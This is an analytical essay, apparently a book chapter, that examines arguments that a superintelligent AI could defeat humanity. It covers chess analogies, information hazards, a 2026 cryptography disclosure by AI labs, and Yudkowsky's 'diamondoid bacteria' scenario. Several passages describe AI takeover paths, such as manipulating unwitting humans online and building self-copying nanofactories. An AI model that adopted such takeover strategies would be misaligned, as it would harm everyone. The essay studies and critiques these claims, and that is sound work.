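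The reviewer also noticed a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can control what an AI ends up wanting. They compare training to evolution, which produced the peacock's tail, and say that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Elsewhere they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things for its own purposes. If some systems are too complicated for anyone to predict, it's odd that a superintelligence could understand biology so quickly.

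They could reply that designing an organism may be easier than predicting what evolution will produce, just as an architect can design a building without being able to predict what a city will look like in a century. But how much easier depends on biology, and the chess analogy provides no evidence about that.

In the book's supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* partly concedes that slow experiments would limit an AI. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Similarly, an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for experimental results.

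Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would wait less than one might suppose. It could get more out of old data, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses turns out to be true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take fifteen years and finished two years early because they kept improving their methods. That's a real but modest saving of time. Their Einstein example is more impressive. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data during the 1919 eclipse, more than three years after Einstein completed it, but a careful physicist could already have seen from Mercury's orbit that the theory was right. However, general relativity is a compact law, and the reviewer was talking about living things, battles and elections.

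Chess players also start with equal forces, so even a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that already own the factories and the weapons. The reviewer points out that the physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park were cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill, but they needed a state's resources to put their ideas into practice, and none of them ended up in charge. Kaveh's objection about physical friction is similar.

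Chess offers some evidence here, because strong players sometimes give weaker ones a head start. The Stockfish essay reports that in November 2020 another program, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. So skill can make up for some missing material. Titotal wanted to find the limit, and asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up before a weak player could beat it. Titotal thought Stockfish would obviously lose with only a king and three pawns.

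The Elo formula doesn't account for a starting handicap, since rated games start level. Yudkowsky and the reviewer disagree about whether an AI with an internet connection and no army is like a player who is two pawns down or one who has only a king and three pawns, and more evidence from chess can't settle that.

The reviewer's best objection is that a person playing against a chess program can run a copy of it and play whatever it recommends, which gives about an even chance. People facing a rogue AI could likewise ask other AIs for help. The best AI would then have to be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI, not just much smarter than people alone, but the reviewer expects rival companies to catch up within months.

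This works if the second AI is on our side, which shifts the argument from what AIs could do to what they would want. Anyone can use Stockfish, but if MIRI is right that nobody can reliably set an AI's goals, the adviser may be no more trustworthy than the attacker. The reviewer thinks people will still be able to make copies of AIs that are willing to help.

### An opponent who knows more of the rules

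Critics say the real world is too messy for the comparison with chess. Yudkowsky thinks the mess favours whoever is smarter. He told the TED host to imagine sending the design for an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. Even if the design had enough detail for people to build it, they would be surprised when cold air came out, because they didn't know the law relating temperature to pressure.

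Astral Codex Ten (2025) attributes a similar argument to people who speculate about superintelligence. A chimpanzee up a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders or helicopters. Chess novices are better off in this respect because, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, they know a chess program won't knock over the board, even though they can't imagine everything it might do on the board.

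These examples go further than the chess comparison because the chimpanzee didn't know that a hunter could fly, whereas someone who loses to Stockfish knew all the rules beforehand. If a superintelligence could likewise do things we don't know are possible, its path would be even harder to predict than Stockfish's.

But the outcome would be harder to predict as well. People are confident that Stockfish will win because they know exactly what chess allows and have watched programs win for decades. If nobody knows what nature allows, nobody knows whether an AI with few resources could defeat everyone quickly. Someone who had never heard of helicopters or perpetual-motion machines couldn't have said in advance that only helicopters were possible. Yudkowsky's air conditioner example therefore supports the claim that the path is unpredictable but somewhat weakens the claim that the outcome is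 predictable.

Some paths may also be easier to foresee than he suggests. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that they would probably have at least considered any energy technology a superintelligence built. If the same is true of other technologies, people could list the kinds of thing an AI might do even if they couldn't say which it would choose.

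### How far skill extends

In his 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky answered another doubt, about whether anything could be much smarter than people. The main character, Mr Humman, belongs to a small-town chess club and believes that he has reached the top tier of players, where nobody is really better than anybody else. He gives himself a 40 percent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa looks it up and tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 to have those odds against a player rated 2400. (Under the Elo formula, a player rated 70 points below their opponent has an expected score of 0.40.) Humman loses badly, doesn't notice how badly, and puts it down to luck. He already knew every idea he saw his opponent use, so he can't imagine what better moves would be like.

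Humman reasons the same way about AI. People have language and abstract thought, he says, so they have reached the top tier of intelligence and nothing can be truly smarter. Tessa replies that a human brain runs on twenty watts and that the width of a woman's hips limits the brain's size, so it would be strange if it were the best brain possible. When Humman says that an AI would still need as many experiments as people do, she answers that inventors have often come up with good ideas years after those ideas would have been usable. She also mentions AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists once had to work out by slow X-ray studies.

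Some of her other examples come from war rather than board games. Unarmed soldiers don't charge at tanks, and if modern Russia found a portal to a continent of hunter-gatherers, it could take their land. Anyone could predict the winner of either conflict without seeing a battle plan, so large gaps in ability do decide conflicts outside games. But the tank crew and the Russian army already have their weapons. An AI would have to acquire equivalent power while its opponents were still armed, and the Understanding AI reviewer doubts that it could.

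Several readers who agreed with the story's message still disliked it as a story. One complained that nobody influential in the AI debate reasons like Humman, and that Yudkowsky should have answered the informed critics instead. This complaint seems fair in the case of the Understanding AI reviewer, who never denies that machines could be smarter than people.

Another reader brought up *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind. The paper suggests that players of similar skill can have styles that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but that such circles become less common as players approach perfect play. When players are far apart in skill, the better one wins. This supports Tessa's view, at least for games.

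How much skill matters also depends on the game. Stockfish is no better than a toddler at guessing coin tosses. AI Impacts, a research group, similarly points out that in chaotic systems, a tiny uncertainty at the start makes reliable prediction impossible for any intelligence. A clever strategist might avoid plans that depend on such predictions, but that isn't always possible in a war or an election. So even if an AI would be much smarter than us, we can't judge its odds of winning without knowing what the contest is.

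Epoch AI, a research group, complains in *the missing half of ai futurism debates* that people have thought a lot about how good AIs might be but neglected how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It wants researchers to choose one technology, define it concretely and state their assumptions about the AIs that would build it. Such work would give a sceptic something to check even if nobody ever learned which path an AI would take.

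Yudkowsky doesn't attempt this in his story, which ends when two mosquito-sized robots land on Humman and Tessa and kill them. He doesn't explain where the robots came from.

### What a listener has to grant first

Earlier in 2023, before the TED talk, Yudkowsky took questions from listeners of Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. According to the published *Transcript*, one asked how an AI could do anything with our atoms without someone acting for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. He said they would first get people to do things for them, then build faster machinery of their own. David Hoffman, one of the hosts, suggested that this must depend on advances in robotics. "No, it depends on the AI being smart," Yudkowsky replied,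 arguing that the AI would invent whatever technology it needed.

Hoffman had asked how AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky answered by describing how far its abilities would exceed ours. This is a reasonable answer for a listener who already believes that an AI will come into conflict with humanity and will be as far above us as Stockfish is above a club player. Such a listener may still be curious about the means, as one might be about how Stockfish will win. A listener who doubts that there will be a conflict, or that the gap will be so large, learns nothing from the comparison because it assumes what they doubt. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed "Would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?" among three questions that the book leaves open. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book's chapter "We'd Lose" explains how AI could beat humanity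 in a fight.

Yudkowsky eventually gave the TED host some possibilities. He said an AI might be extraordinarily persuasive or develop its own synthetic biology, and warned that his suggestions would get harder to follow as he went on. The host took this to mean that Yudkowsky knew of some terrifying possibilities but expected the AI to think of something more devious, and asked how likely that was. "Which part? That they're smarter than I am?" Yudkowsky said, and the audience laughed. The host said that wasn't the part he meant, and asked why an AI would want to do such a thing. They spent the next part of the conversation on motive and didn't return to the means.

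## Refusing because the details could be dangerous

Some people who warn of extinction say they know how it could happen but won't tell. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter claimed to have a few very specific and quite plausible world-ending scenarios, but had hesitated to share them in case somebody carried one out. The commenter thought the warning was less persuasive without detailed scenarios, and asked when the benefit of sharing them would outweigh the danger.

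Another participant argued that whoever controls the first superintelligence will already have heard of the realistic disasters, because governments and technology companies pay people to imagine them. The participant added that 99.9999999 percent of the audience couldn't carry out a plan to cause one even if they devoted their lives to it. Nobody measured that figure, but taken literally it leaves about eight people in a world of eight billion who could, and one person may be enough to carry out a dangerous plan.

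### What makes information hazardous

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. If a path to extinction wouldn't work, publishing it creates no information hazard in his sense. Anyone who refuses to describe a path because the details could be dangerous is therefore also claiming that at least part of it would work, and the refusal stops listeners from checking that claim.

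Bostrom calls dangerous specific facts, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, data hazards. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. A capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and if he learns merely that somebody has succeeded, he knows that the attempt is worth making. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already published, because an attacker who learns which of the many ways to do harm most worry experts has far fewer to consider.

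Someone who answers the "how" question can easily leave out the data, but the idea is harder to leave out because it is the answer. Any answer also draws attention to the idea, and so does refusing to give one. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary may conclude that a guarded idea is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a person who claims to know how to kill everyone but refuses to explain tells any attacker who believes them that there is a method to find.

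The case for withholding details also depends on who could use them. A method that only a superintelligence could carry out wouldn't help a terrorist, and a superintelligence would presumably find it unaided. So danger is a good reason to withhold methods that people could carry out themselves, now or fairly soon. Engineered disease is the obvious example, and the clearest refusals come from people who work on preventing it.

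Publishing a dangerous idea early can do real harm even if, as people often object, others will think of it anyway. Some biosecurity specialists illustrate this with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5 percent of all catastrophic biological risk over the next thirty years. If nobody publishes the design, someone will rediscover it in ten years and everyone will then discuss it. Assuming the risk is the same in each year that people know about the design, publishing it today gives attackers thirty years instead of twenty and raises its contribution from 5 percent of the original total risk to 7.5 percent.

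Bostrom says the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm and ignorance has its own dangers.

### Biological risks that nobody would explain

David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes sceptically about high estimates of existential risk, began a series of posts on biological threats by asking senior members of the effective altruism movement what exactly the danger was. Members of this movement try to do as much good as they can and often worry about extinction, and some of those he asked worked in biosecurity. They told him that they couldn't give details because the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they ask a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, to assess their concerns independently, but they refused. One of them understood why he couldn't believe them without a detailed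 argument, and said they could accept that.

Nobody would describe the threat to Thorstad (2023), so in *Exaggerating the risks* he turned to what the movement had published. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Thorstad went through Ord's arguments and found mostly familiar facts that sceptics also accept, about laboratory accidents, old weapons programmes and cheaper biotechnology. He thought an estimate that high needed far more support.

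A published argument may be thin because its author deliberately left out dangerous details. When a reader objected that a popular book shouldn't have discussed bioweapons at all, its author replied that experts had given extensive advice on information hazards and that the text left things out accordingly. Readers of such a book can't tell whether a gap in the argument reflects missing evidence or a deliberate omission.

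Some of Thorstad's readers thought he held Ord to a higher standard than himself. He had written that most experts were deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, but one reader checked an earlier post in the series for support and found two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four. Another pointed to a forecasting tournament in which specialists raised their estimate of the risk from 0.7 to 1 percent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, lowered theirs from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. Thorstad had cited only the superforecasters. The specialists may not be typical, though, because about 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

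Outsiders have good reason to want the details when people who have studied a question disagree by a factor of a hundred. But arguing about those details in public would itself be dangerous, because sceptics would have to list the obstacles to an attack and believers would have to explain how to get round them. One reader of an analysis of engineered pandemics, who was generally glad to see people challenge common views, was uncomfortable that it included both the obstacles and ways round them.

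Withholding the details damages specialists' credibility. A professor who broadly sympathised with the movement couldn't understand how its biosecurity specialists expected to solve a problem whose nature they couldn't discuss. The organiser of a local group said that biologists and engineers who would have suited the work were dismissing it because they couldn't find out which threats actually worried specialists. A specialist replied that any description detailed enough to convince such people might well do more harm than good.

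The same specialist thought this mattered less than the organiser feared, because few people outside the movement need to hear that a pandemic could kill everyone before they will help prevent one that could kill millions. That's a sensible reason for anyone who wants better pandemic defences to stop arguing about extinction, but it doesn't help people whose whole claim is that everyone will die.

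It is also hard to ask for large sums without explaining what they are for. One researcher estimated that buying powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, assuming $500 each, and that they would last about five years. A finance minister would want to know what kind of disease called for them and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain that saying "Info hazard!" ends discussion without argument, since the reasons for silence might be hazardous too. A newcomer then can't tell whether the refusal is a careful judgment or a habit. Experts don't share a standard for disclosure either. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* gives the views of eleven biosecurity experts, who spoke anonymously so they could be candid. One advised disclosing information publicly only when absolutely necessary, while another wanted people to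 consider why they were sharing it and how doing so would affect their credibility.

### What AI companies have kept back

AI companies have also asked the public to trust evidence that it can't see. *Propaganda or Science* examines every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models, which anyone can download and modify. The best evidence was statements from Anthropic, based on its own interpretation of data that only it could see. Everything else ultimately depended on one experiment without a control group, so nobody could tell how well the participants would have done without an AI.

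*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by researchers from several universities and AI companies, found that many studies were speculative or limited in their methods and transparency. It concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

That conclusion is now two years old, and *how to solve ai biosecurity* argues that things have changed alarmingly fast since. It describes an investigation in which Times reporters used transcripts of chatbot conversations and concluded that even publicly available models could do more than pass on dangerous facts, and that some had helped to plan attacks. Reporters with such transcripts can tell readers what kind of help a chatbot gave without printing the instructions. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out an attack on the scale that Anthropic's chief executive,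 Dario Amodei, fears, and that well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

### How much a refusal tells a listener

People can have reasons to pretend to know a secret. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, whose writing on national security secrecy describes a culture in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". A speaker on stage may also find it less embarrassing to say "I'd rather not" than "I don't know".

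Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker has a sound path to extinction in mind. Suppose also that speakers who have one refuse to describe it 90 percent of the time, and speakers who have none refuse 80 percent of the time. Out of 200 speakers, 90 of the 100 with a path would refuse, as would 80 of the 100 without one. Of those 170 refusals, 90, or 53 percent, come from speakers with a sound path, so hearing a refusal raises the listener's estimate from 50 percent to 53 percent.

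These rates are invented, but the result depends only on their ratio. If people who know of no workable path refuse nearly as often as people who do, a refusal is almost no evidence that someone knows one. Sceptics sometimes mistake a refusal for proof of a bluff, but most people who did know a workable path would also refuse.

Refusing a private check is stronger evidence that someone has no sound path to extinction. Thorstad's contacts wouldn't take their concerns even to a health agency. Suppose 40 percent of people with a sound path would refuse such a check, and 90 percent of people without one. A listener who thought it 50 percent likely that the contacts had a sound path should then lower that to 31 percent when they refuse. Thorstad's contacts may have had good reasons for refusing, but he couldn't see those reasons any more than he could see the threat. Anyone who learns a secret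 can leak it, and governments have run biological weapons programmes of their own.

### Being believed without telling

A speaker who won't publish the details can still show them to somebody whom listeners trust. If that person vouches for 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, then out of 200 claims, half of them true, 90 true ones and 10 false ones will pass. Outside confirmation moves the listener from 50 percent to 90. The same rates give these results for listeners who start elsewhere:

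| Belief beforehand that the speaker has a sound path | After a refusal | After outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% |
| 50% | 53% | 90% |
| 90% | 91% | 99% |

A firm sceptic remains fairly sceptical after one confirmation but has some reason to look further. Even a sceptic who accepts that a sound path exists may doubt that any AI would take it.

How much a confirmation helps depends almost entirely on how strict the confirmer is. A friend who vouches for 80 percent of false claims leaves the listener 53 percent confident, the same as after the refusal. A useful confirmer has to know the subject and be free to say in public that the claim failed.

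A cryptographic commitment can prove only that a speaker had a particular document by a certain date. The speaker puts the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the document, or find a second document that produces the same string. (A careful speaker adds some random characters first, so that nobody can test a guess at the contents.) When the speaker releases the document later, anyone can repeat the procedure and check that the strings match. Robert Hooke did something similar when he published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in 1676 and gave the solution two years later.

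A commitment proves that the speaker had the document on a certain date and hasn't altered it since. It doesn't show that the document is any good, and a speaker could commit to a dozen predictions and open only the one that came true. If the document describes a way to kill everyone, opening it before the catastrophe would release the hazard, and nobody would be alive to read it afterward. Such a commitment would be useful only if someone built a defence that made the method harmless, or if the speaker opened it privately to a confirmer.

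The speaker can also brief a government before speaking publicly. Officials then have time to prepare a defence. They can also contradict the speaker later, which makes bluffing riskier than in an interview. But the public learns very little from the briefing unless the government comments on it.

### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

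In October, Birch (2026) considered in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* why a list of 376 papers from OpenAI contained no cryptography. By late November, some people were speculating that the labs had results too dangerous to publish, though Cook (2026) gave a reason to doubt this in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*.

Meanwhile, false claims spread on social media that someone had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a "very significant" result that didn't concern RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one of which described a new way for a future quantum computer to attack encryption standards designed to resist such machines, though it posed no immediate threat. According to the later joint statement, the withheld weaknesses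 were unrelated to these papers. People who suspected that the silence concealed a real discovery were partly right, but they had no way of knowing which systems to worry about.

The official warnings were confusing too. On 2 December three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

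The plainest confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He told journalists on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but wouldn't identify the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

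An outsider had good reason to believe this. Companies that sell AI benefit when people think their models are powerful, so their own statement deserved some suspicion, but the British agency has no model to sell and would embarrass itself by vouching for a mistake. However, Whitehouse didn't tell journalists whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves. If a listener starts out 50 percent confident, and each government is nine times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one, the American confirmation raises that confidence to 90 percent. The British confirmation raises it to about 99 percent if British mathematicians did their own check, but leaves it at 90 if Britain was repeating what the Americans had told it.

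Both companies also moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer "post-quantum" standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive, and companies that were bluffing would have little reason to pay for it.

Withholding the methods did defenders less harm than one might expect, because the new standards rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. An organisation could follow the advice and switch without knowing which of its old algorithms was weak. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), which the British agency published that week, warned that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to and that their approach had to keep pace. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic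 apocalypse was imminent. But bitcoin owners, for instance, couldn't learn from the statement whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind their transactions.

In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data but released the idea, so rival laboratories and hostile governments now know that there is something to find and that an AI can find it. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have accepted this consequence. They pointed out that American labs weren't the only ones doing research, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

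Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme still being evaluated as a possible standard. Birch explains that for the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme. No working system was at risk, so the company could publish the result and have it checked by the people best placed to object.

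### Why an extinction scenario is harder to confirm

The attack on HAWK was also unusually easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that with a full attack, you can send over the code and let anyone see that it recovers keys. A sceptical official doesn't have to follow the reasoning or trust the person who did it. Anthropic had also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and Green says that kind of speed-up is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts often still have to check that the theorem means what everyone thinks it means.

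Nobody can test an extinction scenario by running it. Its author could show it to a panel of experts, where a virologist might check one step and an electrical engineer another. But the panel would also have to judge whether people would notice in time, how governments would respond and whether anyone could survive somewhere remote. If the scenario relies on a superintelligence, the panel would have to guess at the abilities of a machine that nobody has built. Panels that face such questions will reject more sound scenarios and approve more unsound ones. If a panel approved 60 percent of sound scenarios and 40 percent of unsound ones, its approval would raise a listener's confidence that a scenario was sound from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

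Choosing the panel would also cause arguments. Sceptics would discount approval from people who already expected AI to kill everyone. Approval from someone like Thorstad would be far more convincing, because he would be unlikely to approve a weak scenario. But he would have to agree to keep the details secret, and the author would have to trust him to do so.

AI companies could go further than this by letting outside researchers inspect their experiments on biological risk, even though there is no attack to inspect. The researchers could check whether an experiment had a control group and how much better participants did with an AI's help, then publish those results without revealing the tasks. A company that allowed this could answer the complaint in *Propaganda or Science*.

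The commenter with the world-ending scenarios has less to show, but could still give strangers some reason to believe the scenarios without posting them online. A biosecurity specialist and a sceptic could read them in confidence and each say publicly whether they found them plausible. If a scenario depends on a weakness that can be repaired, whoever can repair it ought to hear about it first. And if the commenter only wants to convince people that some path to extinction exists, they could describe a different one that no attacker could follow.

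## Offering an example that nobody could use: nanotechnology

The best-known example of this kind is in Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points about why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) In the second point, an AI uses the internet to get people to make biological components, and the people don't know who they are working for. The components form a microscopic factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria but much tougher. These machines run on sunlight, copy themselves using common elements in the air and spread around the world, and then everyone dies at the same moment.

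Yudkowsky called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". They would be built molecule by molecule, an approach known as molecular nanotechnology that Eric Drexler championed in the 1980s. Nobody can build such machines today, so Yudkowsky's description would not help a terrorist kill anyone.

### What one example can prove

Yudkowsky calls his nanotechnology story a "lower-bound model". He isn't forecasting that an AI will use nanotechnology. If a human can think of one way for an AI to kill everyone, a superintelligence has at least that way available and probably better ones. He writes that losing a conflict with such an AI looks "at least as deadly as" everybody suddenly falling over dead.

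The nanotechnology example sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if such machines are physically possible and an AI could get from an internet connection to a working factory. If nobody knows whether an AI could do that, the example shows only that nobody has ruled the path out. That is a fair answer to someone who calls extinction impossible, but it gives little support to someone who puts the chance above 90 percent.

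Nobody knows how to carry out the middle steps of the nanotechnology example. This makes the example safe to give, because an attacker can't follow it, but it also means that a sceptic can't check those steps.

### Why Yudkowsky chose it

Yudkowsky gives one reason in *AGI ruin* for choosing nanotechnology as his example. He says there has been "pretty detailed analysis" of the least that nanotechnology should be able to do, and that this minimum is enough for his argument. He doesn't say he chose the example because an attacker couldn't use it, though a reader might easily assume so.

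Elsewhere in the list, he chooses an example because of how people will react to it. He argues that somebody will have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he picked it so that when somebody is outraged, he can truthfully reply that he doesn't advocate it. If he had picked nanotechnology because it was a safe example, he might well have said that too.

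He gave a further reason in a later online discussion, after someone suggested engineered pandemics as an easier example. He replied that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. A disease can't manufacture anything, but machines that copy themselves might both kill people and build whatever the AI needs afterward. The RAND team likewise concluded that an AI would have to keep running without human maintenance. Critics who treat the nanobots purely as an exotic weapon tend to miss their role in manufacturing.

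Other people have guessed at different motives. *For FAI* (friendly AI), a 2013 post by someone with a little experience of materials science, assumes that people bring up nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible by adding detail. One commenter had always taken nanotechnology as one of a dozen technologies an AI might invent or exploit, and others have taken it as a placeholder for anything beyond current understanding.

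Yudkowsky seems to mean it more literally than that. In several later points he uses the ability to build nanotechnology as a measure of how capable an AI must be before a mistake with it would be fatal. He also mentions other dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or building a smarter AI on hacked computers, so his argument wouldn't fail without nanotechnology, though it would need some rewriting.

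### What titotal found

The blogger titotal, whose chess estimates appeared earlier, is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal tried to find out what the phrase meant and how far the research had got.

Google Scholar had no results for the phrase, and an ordinary search led back to Yudkowsky, who seemed to have first used it in a tweet in September 2021. Titotal thought inventing such a term was extremely unwise, because it sounds scientific enough that listeners will look it up, find nothing, and assume the speaker is making things up.

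The example did have real research behind it, however, called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. This research aimed to build structures as stiff as diamond by using mechanical force to place atoms precisely. The Nanofactory Collaboration took this up in the early 2000s. It planned to make a working prototype, then assemble complex structures, then do so on a large scale, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have commercial factories by 2030.

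As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theoretical or computational. One representative paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Letting go of them is the difficult part, because a tool that small can't grip its cargo and has to bond with it instead. Titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which may well pull the brick off too. In the simulation, one version of the tool failed four times out of five and the other failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse together. A later paper reported that the better tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found strange but didn't feel able to assess.

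Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had joined the project after criticising the idea in a debate in 2004. He told titotal by email that his team worked on diamond for ten months and got no more than a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether a tool had put its atoms in the right place. The team switched to silicon and did better, but it only flipped a tiny mechanical switch and didn't assemble anything. Titotal found barely any mention of the diamond work after 2013.

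Asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty replied, "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." Titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. But Titotal also defended the researchers against the charge of pseudoscience, and pointed out that most good ideas fail when somebody tries to build them. The field may not be quite dead, since a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, knew of at least two private companies still pursuing it.

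*Grey goo is unlikely* criticises self-copying machines on other grounds. ("Grey goo" is an old name for nanobots that multiply out of control.) One objection is that a machine made largely of something rare would struggle to find material for copies, since even algae and bacteria often run short of iron. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's version, because he specified machines made of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, presumably to avoid that problem.

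### Whether an AI could do it faster

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed that human scientists probably wouldn't get there soon. But he replied that the post had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of building some very powerful, self-copying factory, and put the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at only 5 percent.

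The two views were closer than they sounded. Titotal was more than 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, but at most 10 percent confident about a diamondoid factory. They mostly disagreed about how long the experiments would take. Titotal argued that an AI relying on people in a laboratory could only work at their pace, and that people would have to build an automated laboratory before it could use one, which would probably take years.

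Kokotajlo answered that the AIs might have "an obedient human nation of servants" and could then build the laboratory in a year or two. Titotal asked why nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and why the AIs would need nanotechnology if they could control people's minds well enough to prevent a warning.

Kokotajlo's reply makes the laboratory work easier to believe, but it changes the example. His AI started with a country, rather than the internet connection and unwitting helper that Yudkowsky's had, so a sceptic would want to know how it got the country. Kokotajlo also admitted that he had more or less made up his 50 percent figure, and said titotal seemed to be doing the same.

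Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023, saying he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond. The new name also caused trouble, because living things are full of covalent bonds too, which are strong links between atoms that share electrons. Yudkowsky meant that much weaker forces hold a folded protein in shape, so a machine without those weak points could be far tougher than a cell. His critics thought his wording was false. A long argument about protein chemistry followed, which can't have persuaded many people either way about whether AI would kill everyone.

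### The forecast for 2010

Nanotechnology is a worse example for Yudkowsky than for most people, because he has predicted disaster from it before. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes an essay he last updated in 1999, in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that people would then misuse it, and that it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he expected a catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and gave human extinction a probability of at least 70 percent.

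So 2010 was his latest date for nanotechnology, not for the end of the world, though he expected the technology to lead to it. At the time, he saw superintelligence as the remedy and wanted people to build it quickly, before nanotechnology arrived.

He was about twenty at the time and has since disowned his early writing. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair and that it deliberately picked out his bad predictions. It still treats the old forecast as informative because, much like his present one, it was an unusually confident prediction of imminent doom from a new technology.

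Most listeners can't judge the relevant physics and chemistry, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker. The failed forecast matters quite a lot to that decision, even though it can't show whether the machines are possible.

### When a bad example counts against the claim

An example remote enough to be safe will usually sound like science fiction. The critic Émile Torres called diamondoid bacteria "patently ridiculous" and, by titotal's account, cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk altogether. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, listed it among the things that had made the subject feel unreal to him.

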